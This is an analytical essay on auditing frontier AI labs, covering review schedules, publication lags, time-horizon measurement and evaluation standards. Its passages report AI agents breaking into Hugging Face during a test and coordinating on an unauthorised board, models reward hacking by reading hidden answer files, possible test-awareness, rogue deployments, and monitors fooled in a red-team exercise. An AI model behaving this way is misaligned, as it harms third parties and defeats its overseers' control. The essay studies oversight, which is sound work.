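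A compute trigger is attractive because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it has used before it knows what the model can do. But the developer itself estimates the adjustment for better algorithms, and much recent progress has not come from bigger training runs. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl attribute the gains of 2025 largely to better methods. All these triggers applied to the developer's own tests, and none required it to let an outsider check the results.

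Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and moved to a fixed schedule of one risk report every three to six months. It requires outside review only under certain conditions. Anthropic said at the time that its models did not yet meet them, so it was running the first reviews as pilots. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the policy's rules on coverage dates, redactions and review. According to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that report covers 24 February to 15 July, a little under five months.

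OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied more on events to trigger reviews. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for an assessment when a new system substantially advances the frontier, or when the company changes how it deploys an existing model and the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a safety review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds, and extends this to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Neither framework sets a fixed timetable for outside review.

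Developers have good reason to want flexibility, since a fixed review date may fall a week before a major release. But under an event-based rule, the developer decides whether a change is "substantial" enough to require a review, which will take up the developer's time and may bring it bad publicity.

### Calendar, event or continuous monitoring

A review on a fixed schedule is hard to avoid because it happens whether or not anyone thinks it is needed. It suits things that change slowly, such as who in the company can stop a release. Its weakness is that things can change before the next review. Bengio and colleagues lead the International AI Safety Report, a yearly survey backed by 30 countries. Within its first year, they concluded that an annual report could not keep up, so they added shorter updates between editions.

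The most common event trigger is a public release. METR thinks this is the wrong event for some risks, because staff may use a model for months before customers do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of a single model at public deployment.

Continuous monitoring can catch changes that happen between reviews. Software could check every hour which safeguards are running, or rerun a small set of tests whenever the model changes. Such monitoring works best for things a computer can measure, so it would do little to help judge whether a safety team feels able to object to a launch.

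The missing biology filter would have been hard for all three to catch. A calendar review of the February report would have started from the report's list of risks, which left out the platforms. No release or incident drew attention to them. Monitoring would have failed too, because the internal setting that switched off the filter also switched off the logs, so the traffic never reached any monitoring system. It would have been better to send a forbidden test request through every route into the model each day and raise an alarm if one got an answer. The Progress Report gives another reason to test the monitors themselves. In METR's March exercise at Anthropic, its researcher disabled or fooled some monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

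### The Hugging Face investigation

The clearest example of a review that followed an event is METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

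METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring software worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

A reviewer investigating an incident has advantages over one making a scheduled visit. METR had a specific set of events to explain and a large written record of them, so it did not have to guess which behaviour to look for or worry that the agents were behaving well because they recognised a test of their honesty. OpenAI also had a strong reason to cooperate, since its customers and the public already knew that something had gone wrong.

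But the review came after the damage, and the victim made the breach public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. A less visible incident might have produced no review. Finding out how often other models would do what these 1,200 agents did in July also takes a wider assessment than an account of this incident.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, examined the most capable internal models at four companies between 16 February and 16 March. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. The report's evidence was almost four months old when the Hugging Face attack began. Anyone who needed to know in July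 what OpenAI's agents could do would have been unwise to rely on the report's conclusion without its warning, though the attack does not prove that conclusion wrong.

### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should state its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid, and should lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. They also propose periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

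For the hacking result, a reviewer might write that the finding holds as long as:

- the developer has not trained the model further or released a more capable one to staff
- no harness in use at the company solves more than 18 of the 40 tasks
- the safeguards listed in the report are running on all traffic
- fewer than 500 employees can run the model as an agent without supervision

If the developer builds a harness that solves 22 tasks, the second condition fails and the finding lapses. Readers should then stop treating the old review as evidence that the model hasn't crossed a threshold, though the lapse doesn't show that it has.

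Anthropic's summer 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Anthropic claimed that its conclusions would also hold for future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Extending conclusions this way saves work when a new model is only slightly different, but it also gives the developer an incentive to define the scope broadly and then decide that its next model falls within it.

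The proposal depends on somebody noticing that a condition has failed and telling the reviewer, and usually only the developer can notice. A contract could require the developer to notify the reviewer within, say, five working days. The reviewer could then mark the published finding as lapsed without revealing why, which would protect secrets better than a new report would. But a duty to notify would not have helped with the biology filter, because Anthropic didn't know that the condition had failed. A finding also needs an expiry date, in case nobody notices the change that should have ended it.

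### How long reviews take to appear

The dates on METR's work show how old the evidence can be by the time the public sees an outside opinion on it.

METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 was the quickest. The report was dated 11 February 2026, and METR responded on 12 March. Anthropic had sent METR a changed version on 3 March, so METR had to review both. The February risk report took longer. METR reviewed that report's section on automated research on 8 May, and a reasonable cut-off date for the report is 24 February, when its successor's coverage starts.

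Anthropic published the August report 30 days after the 15 July cut-off. METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November.

| Subject of the outside review | Evidence dated | Published | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 29 |
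| February risk report, automated research | about 24 February | 8 May | about 73 |
| Internal models at four companies | 16 March | 19 May | 64 |
| Hugging Face attack | 13 July | 26 August | 44 |
| August risk report, misalignment | 15 July | 20 October | 97 |
| August risk report, automated research | 15 July | 5 November | 113 |

Some lags are measured from the date of a document and others from the end of the period or event under review, so they are not quite comparable. But two to four months looks typical for a review of a full risk report.

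Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be watching its AI development more closely. The August report said that the models had not reached this point. METR's review covered the July models, so the lag mattered in November, when readers also needed to know about the models Anthropic had trained since.

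METR gave readers a more recent estimate in a second document published the same day. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) used internal data up to October, and Infobae reports that the work ended on 29 October, a week before publication. METR estimated a speed-up to about twice the earlier pace. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier. Without METR's estimate, readers would have had only that older, lower figure.

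A one-week lag is possible, but it took long preparation. METR had been working with Anthropic's data since August, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that the two organisations had started the process earlier in the year.

### How far ability moves between reviews

Delays matter more when models improve quickly. One common measure of improvement is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. The AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter success rate of 80 per cent. Anthropic put it at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

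Call the interval between reviews I, the lag L and the doubling time D. On the day a review appears, its evidence is already L old. Just before the next one appears, it is L + I old. So:

average age of the newest reviewed result = L + I/2

growth in task length since then = 2^(age/D)

With a doubling time of four months, this gives:

| Interval (months) | Lag (months) | Average age | Growth at average age | Greatest age | Growth at greatest age |
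|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 4.8 times | 15 | 13.5 times |
| 12 | 1 | 7 | 3.4 times | 13 | 9.5 times |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 2.8 times | 9 | 4.8 times |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.2 times | 6 | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 times | 4 | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.8 times | 4 | 2.0 times |

An annual review, which Illinois will require, leaves a long gap even if the reviewer publishes quickly. Reviewing more often is the obvious first step, but once reviews are quarterly, a three-month lag before publication accounts for two-thirds of the average age of the latest published review. Moving to monthly reviews with the same lag would lower that average to 3.5 months. Keeping quarterly reviews but publishing each within a month would lower it to 2.5 months, with the same worst case and a third as many reviews.

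Anthropic's record comes close to the worst case for a twice-yearly review. On 4 November, the most recent outside review of its argument about automated research was METR's from May, which covered a report on the company as it stood in late February. The information was therefore more than eight months old, and at this rate task length would grow about fourfold in that time.

The lag also shortens the time a finding is useful after publication. Suppose readers agree to stop relying on a review once task length has doubled since its evidence was collected. If task length doubles every four months, METR's review of the July models would have expired on 15 November, ten days after it came out.

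These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. If the doubling time were a tenth shorter, at 3.6 months, then under annual review with a three-month lag, task length would be 5.7 times higher by the time results reached their average age. The growth would be more than eightfold with the 89-day doubling time that METR (2026) estimated in January for models since 2024, and 2.4 times with the seven months in METR's original work. Under quarterly review, the growth varies much less, from 1.6 times with a seven-month doubling time to 2.4 times with 3.6 months.

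### Why task length is not a measure of risk

A model that can complete tasks four times as long is not four times as dangerous. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and hacking, and they are self-contained, with clear success criteria that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier work, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure also doesn't cover whether a model would try to do harm or whether a safeguard would stop it.

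Risk may change in jumps. Four doublings in performance on software tasks could make no difference to a biology threshold if the model still can't do one essential laboratory step. A small improvement in that step could then matter a great deal.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on task length badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of research task agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But OpenAI's figures still show fast change by another measure. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate doubled from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take people two to four hours, and rose from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours.

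Naam's objection is a good reason not to read the table as a forecast of what models will do in an office or laboratory. The objection is weaker for hacking, because real attacks, like METR's tasks, often have a clear test of success. According to ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times could also shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would hardly affect the staleness calculation, which uses only the rate of growth, but it would matter to a reviewer deciding whether a model had passed an eight-hour threshold.

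### The costs of reviewing more often

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon. It first tests harnesses on a small set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs. The runs should take around a day, but the software breaks and some tasks need repairs. Staff then check suspicious successes in case the model cheated. METR does not promise to cover every important release, and it has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon.

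Deep reviews take far longer. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took 11 weeks. If three developers each had a review like that every quarter, the 12 reviews would take 132 weeks of work a year and require at least three full-time teams. METR hired more researchers between March and June 2026, but it describes its capacity for evaluations as limited.

Doing less in each review could help reviewers keep up, but it does not guarantee a quicker result, especially if the same few people are also working on something larger. Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. It still came out 97 days after the report's cut-off, a delay only 16 days shorter than for the review that drew on extensive internal data. The evidence from company accounts also gives little reason to expect much from frequent light reviews.

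Each review also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to gather records, give interviews and check drafts for confidential information. Many of them would probably otherwise be running safety tests. Some of this work could be done once rather than every quarter. The two sides could agree in advance what the developer may redact and how many days it has to respond, and the reviewer could keep its access between reviews. These steps would also shorten the lag, so they are a better first step than doubling the number of reviews.

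Measuring more often is also pointless if the test can no longer distinguish between models. METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Reviewers might do more good by building harder tasks than by rerunning the old ones. However, models can become unavailable while reviewers wait for new tasks. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had tested with the old set, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

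## Where capability evaluation lacks fixed standards

Harder tasks would help reviewers tell new models apart, but someone would still have to decide what counts as solving a task and how high a score is too high. A financial auditor can settle most questions of this kind by looking up accounting standards, which determine when a sale becomes revenue and when a lease counts as debt, and then check whether the company followed them. Capability evaluation has no agreed equivalent, and in 2026 the choice of how to count cheating changed one model's result by a factor of more than 20.

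### Five tests for criteria

The IAASB's general assurance standard allows a reviewer to take on an engagement only if the criteria are suitable, which means they must have five characteristics:

- Relevance: the information they produce helps users make decisions.
- Completeness: that information leaves out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different reviewers who apply the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
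- Neutrality: the information is free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended users can understand it.

Users must also be able to see the criteria. Vague descriptions of expectations or one person's judgement of their own experience are not suitable criteria. Criteria that a recognised body issued after an open process are presumed suitable unless there are signs that they are not. This presumption doesn't cover criteria that a company wrote for itself.

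Relevance is already hard to establish for METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of AI ability. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or threaten humanity. The tasks involve no other agents, and few of them penalise mistakes or require the model to economise on a scarce resource. Witkin also objects that the human completion times came from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. As with Naam's criticism, this matters less for assessing hacking ability, but a reviewer couldn't use the measure alone to judge whether a model can run a research programme.

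METR has tried to widen the measure. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update on abilities relevant to AI research that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

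Tasks such as proposing evaluations are more relevant to automated research, but they are harder to score consistently. A computer can check whether a program runs, whereas people have to judge a proposed evaluation, and a different group of judges might have liked some of the proposals more.

A single score is less complete when it covers very different kinds of work, and no standard sets how much of each kind a test should include. OpenAI estimated in its update on research acceleration that its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. In a hypothetical test with 60 per cent monitoring tasks, 20 per cent launching tasks and 20 per cent coding tasks, the agents would score 59 per cent. With 20 per cent monitoring tasks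 and 60 per cent coding tasks instead, they would score 38 per cent.

Time horizons are also easy to misunderstand, since a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the model works alone for 12 hours. Developers write their own capability thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, uses thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons that the company had updated since its previous report. The changes may have been improvements, but an outside body would have set the thresholds more neutrally.

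### Counting attempts in which the model cheated

Models sometimes cheat in tests by earning credit without doing the intended work, for example by reading a hidden answer file. Evaluators call this reward hacking. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR cautioned that the figures were not robust.

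The estimates can differ so much because of how METR calculates a horizon. It measures how often a model succeeds at each task, then fits a curve to those success rates:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is 50 per cent. A few results on the longest tasks can change h substantially, since the suite contains few such tasks.

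Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves three honestly, reaches a correct answer by cheating on four and fails three. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent. If it excludes those four attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50 per cent. If it counts them as successes, the rate is 70 per cent. On these results alone, the model's 50 per cent time horizon could be shorter than 16 hours, exactly 16 hours or longer.

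Each method is open to reasonable objections. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding these attempts leaves an unrepresentative sample if models cheat more on hard tasks. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model didn't do, although a model that can break the scoring software has shown an ability that matters for security.

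For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. With a doubling time of four months, that equals about 18 months of progress. METR considered its tasks reliable only up to 16 hours, and the two higher figures are well beyond that. The discrepancy for GPT-5.4 was smaller. Its horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed successes that came from cheating, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

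Accountants face a similar question when a customer can return goods after a sale, but accounting standards specify how to record the sale. A reviewer of GPT-5.6 Sol's result could confirm that METR had calculated all three figures correctly but would have no rule for choosing among them.

### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, that puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure. OpenAI announced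 that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only of the Provider Adapter score.

Both scores can be right because they support different claims. OpenAI recommends that evaluators comparing models use a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have. A test of safeguards should imitate the strongest credible attack from the kind of adversary the claim concerns. Britain's AI Security Institute did this with GPT-5.5. Its experts used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that carried one method of bypassing the safeguards from message to message. The method worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

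The 99.9 per cent would normally be the more relevant kind of figure for a safety threshold, because an attacker has no reason to use a weaker harness. But nobody can say how much effort is enough. In one of the institute's hacking tests, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says evaluators should present such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability. This is sensible, but a developer that needs to show its model is below a limit cannot do so with a lower bound.

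OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. For example, if each attempt costs $200 and a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, each success costs $4,000 on average. A criminal group could easily afford that, even though a 5 per cent success rate sounds reassuring.

### Faulty test questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that developers long used to compare coding models. OpenAI had paid software developers to screen the problems in 2024. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored as little as 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises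 scores.

OpenAI audited the parts of the set where models failed rather than a random sample, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and could easily miss tests that were too lenient.

FrontierMath had a similar problem, though specialists had written its very difficult mathematics questions. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, was corrected almost a year after its launch and shrank from 50 problems to 43. A reviewer who had checked an earlier score against the official answers would have repeated any errors in them.

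Both organisations published the faults in tests they had helped to build, without a regulator requiring it. But most of the tests that matter for biology and hacking thresholds are private, partly so that models can't learn the answers, and this makes outsiders less likely to notice errors in them.

Sound questions don't help much if the model recognises the test, and Apollo Research found signs of this in GPT-5.5. It tested the model with and without a warning that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered nearly everything correctly when warned, so there was little sign that it was hiding its ability. But in 52 per cent of the samples with the warning, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without it. The scores are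 somewhat reassuring, but they might have been different if the model had suspected nothing.

### Anthropic's factor of two

The version of Anthropic's early-warning threshold for faster AI research that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the faster pace can plausibly be attributed to AI doing the research rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

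Anthropic stated in its August risk report that its models had not reached this point, but in its November review, METR found it plausible that they had. That same week, Anthropic told investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Although METR had seen extensive internal data, the answer still depended on several choices. METR's estimate that progress was 1.9 times as fast came from Anthropic's version of a benchmark index. That index mostly reflects well-specified tasks, but the policy refers to overall capabilities. A broader measure might have given a lower figure, given how poorly models did on judgement tasks in METR's November update.

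A small change in the baseline could also change the answer. METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. In an invented example, if the index now rises by 19 points a year and rose by 10 points a year in the baseline period, the ratio is 1.9. Someone who argued that AI was already helping in 2025 might choose a slightly earlier period, and if the index rose by 9 points a year in that period, the ratio would be 2.1.

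The second condition is also open to interpretation. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. One reading counts only that share, which gives a pace of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old one. Another counts the whole acceleration because most of it plausibly came from AI. The policy's use of the word "plausibly" supports the second reading.

The estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter, because its 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values well below and well above the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, wrote in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." Specialists' earlier expectations did not help much either. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

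A doubling of overall progress also implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its study, estimates this in three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, the methods must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. If methods had supplied 60 per cent of earlier progress, for instance, they would now have to improve (2 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 2.7 times as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
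2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally and the first stays on its old path, the contribution of labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so today's figure must be higher still, perhaps about 10 times.

This is consistent with the figure of 12 from the staff polls, but METR had little confidence in those polls, and Cotra calls her own estimate very uncertain. The calculation shows why a threshold has to specify the quantity it refers to, since a company whose researchers had only become twice as productive would be far from this threshold.

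In the accounting terms I use here, the threshold is relevant and fairly understandable but not reliable, because competent reviewers with the same data could reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic could partly fix this by publishing the index, the baseline period and the rule for attributing the speed-up before the next measurement. It would also need to say whether the central estimate or only the top of the range has to reach two.

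### What auditors do when rules are loose

Financial auditors sometimes have to apply vague standards. In *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards* (1996), Hackenbrack and Nelson gave auditors cases in which the accounting rule was imprecise and varied the risk of the engagement. The auditors tended to accept the aggressive treatment the client wanted when the risk was moderate, and to require a conservative one when it was high. In both situations they justified the decision with an interpretation of the same rule that supported it.

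A reviewer of GPT-5.6 Sol could likewise choose whichever of the three horizons suited its interests. It could give good technical reasons for 11.3 hours if it feared losing OpenAI as a client, or for 270 hours if it feared blame for a disaster.

Precise standards also create problems. *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) examines 515 attempts by clients to manipulate their profits, as described by 253 auditors at a large firm. Managers were more likely to rely on favourable judgements when standards were imprecise, and more likely to structure transactions to satisfy the wording when standards were precise. In each case, auditors were less likely to demand a correction to that kind of attempt. They were also less likely to demand corrections from large clients.

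Leases are the classic example of companies working around a precise threshold. Under one test in an old American rule, a lease counted as a purchase if the payments were worth at least 90 per cent of the asset's value, so companies wrote leases with payments worth 89 per cent. A developer could do the same with a precise AI threshold. If the threshold were half of a fixed set of 40 tasks, with one attempt at each, the developer could train the model less on those skills or release it with a harness that let it complete only 19. The survey relied on what auditors remembered and chose to report, so it doesn't show how common each tactic was, but it is a good reason not to expect a numerical cut-off to solve everything.

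Some estimates in company accounts are so uncertain that no rule could make them precise. Auditors plan their work around materiality, the size of error that could change a user's decision. A company with a profit of $100 million might have a materiality of $5 million. If it owns assets with no market price, it could reasonably value them at anything from $900 million to $1 billion, a range 20 times the materiality. In *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates* (2012), Christensen, Glover and Wood showed that real companies report estimates whose uncertainty greatly exceeds materiality, and questioned whether auditors can give the usual high level of assurance about them.

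Time horizons have the same problem. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures to show where its ability ended, and many of the human completion times for long tasks were guesses. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", as Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). If a developer had promised stronger safeguards at 24 hours, a reviewer could not have given reasonable assurance that this model was below the limit.

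When many reviewers measure something without a common standard, their results can differ widely, as they do in sustainability ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The correlation between the ratings of the two largest credit rating agencies is above 0.9.

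The researchers traced 56 per cent of the disagreement to measurement, because agencies assessed the same attribute in different ways. One might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. A further 38 per cent came from agencies including different attributes, and only 6 per cent from the weights they gave them. An agency that rated a company well overall also tended to give it better marks in separate categories.

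If AI evaluators all agreed to test hacking, biology and automated research, this would probably remove only part of their disagreement, since they could still measure hacking with different harnesses and budgets. Publishing several conflicting scores might show the uncertainty more honestly than publishing a single confident one, but it would also let each developer quote the score it liked best.

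### What a reviewer can still offer

Without suitable criteria, a reviewer should not give an assurance opinion that a model is below a threshold. The reviewer can still do useful work, most simply by carrying out agreed procedures, for which the IAASB has a separate standard. In the invented hacking case, the reviewer could rerun the 40 tasks with two harnesses, count cheating in three ways and publish all six scores, so that readers could see how much the result depended on the harness and the way cheating was counted.

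Replication would show whether someone else can get the developer's result, but the two sides need to agree beforehand on how closely the results must match. If a model has a 35 per cent chance of solving each of 40 tasks, two runs will differ by five or more successes about 29 per cent of the time by chance alone. A reviewer who finds 19 successes after the developer reported 14 has therefore not shown that the developer lied. Several runs would be much more informative than one.

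A company's own policy can provide criteria for narrower questions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, it received the internal evidence Anthropic had used to determine that Claude Opus 4 did not exceed the ASL-4 autonomy threshold. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards for models that exceed this threshold. With such evidence, a reviewer can check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the results supported its conclusion. If the policy is vague, the reviewer can at least identify the ambiguous wording.

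Reviewers can also ask a developer specific questions about its tests. METR did this for GPT-5 with an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. Financial auditors similarly ask managers for written statements, but do not accept them as a substitute for other evidence. Still, a developer would find it harder to excuse a false answer than to excuse leaving information out of a system card.

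A reviewer can also disagree and explain why, even without an agreed cut-off. METR did this in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which assessed the February report, and again in its November review. Readers have to follow the argument, which takes more work than reading "pass" or "fail", and redactions can remove the evidence they need to judge it.

### Evidence first or audits first

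In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which focuses on the risk that people lose control of AI systems, Cotra says she thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. She calls the science of this risk nascent and says companies' claims about it are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor could confirm every claim and still leave some of those questions unanswered.

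She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could form their own view of difficult scientific judgements. Competitors could learn from each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from faster AI development than company staff do, could help set standards. Publication would also make careless or overly friendly evaluators easier to recognise.

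Brundage and colleagues accept that the highest levels of assurance are not feasible yet but want audits to start at the lowest level now. They argue that publication alone is not enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details secret and outsiders may need experts to interpret them. Reviewers can also learn by doing the work. British companies had auditors for more than a century before the country's first formal accounting standard appeared in 1971.

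The historical comparison is limited because early auditors could count cash and match entries with receipts, while nobody can count a model's undiscovered abilities. Cotra's approach also depends on companies allowing publication. Six weeks after her article, METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its study of Anthropic's pace. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came closer to her ideal. It included an appendix on methods, though METR did not share its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

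The two positions suit different kinds of claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. Auditors could already check questions of fact, such as whether a developer ran 40 tasks or 45, or whether a safeguard covered all traffic. But whether a model would resist human control is still a research question, and an audit opinion on it now would give a company more credibility than the evidence supports. Cotra is right that publishing the evidence should come first in such cases. She also considers checking compliance with safety policies a valuable role for outsiders.

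### Draft standards

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI details what an evaluation report should contain. It asks evaluators to name the claim they are testing, describe the tasks and the exact system, and report the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money. It also asks them to explain how they chose the harness and checked for cheating, refusals, broken tasks, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance. A report that followed this advice would be much more complete and understandable than the usual sentence in a system card.

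The playbook would help less with reliability. It would have required METR to disclose how it counted cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR did anyway, but it has no rule for choosing among the three results. It sets no thresholds and leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, which OpenAI says needs more work. Its reporting requirements are also subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns".

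OpenAI wrote the playbook, so it is also guiding reviews of its own models. It asks evaluators to run at least one baseline of its models in Codex, its coding agent. This is reasonable for a safety test, since a model should show more of its ability in a familiar harness. But OpenAI also gives Codex as an example of a shared harness for comparing coding agents, and Codex might favour the models OpenAI built it for. An evaluator could easily check this by repeating the comparison in a rival's harness.

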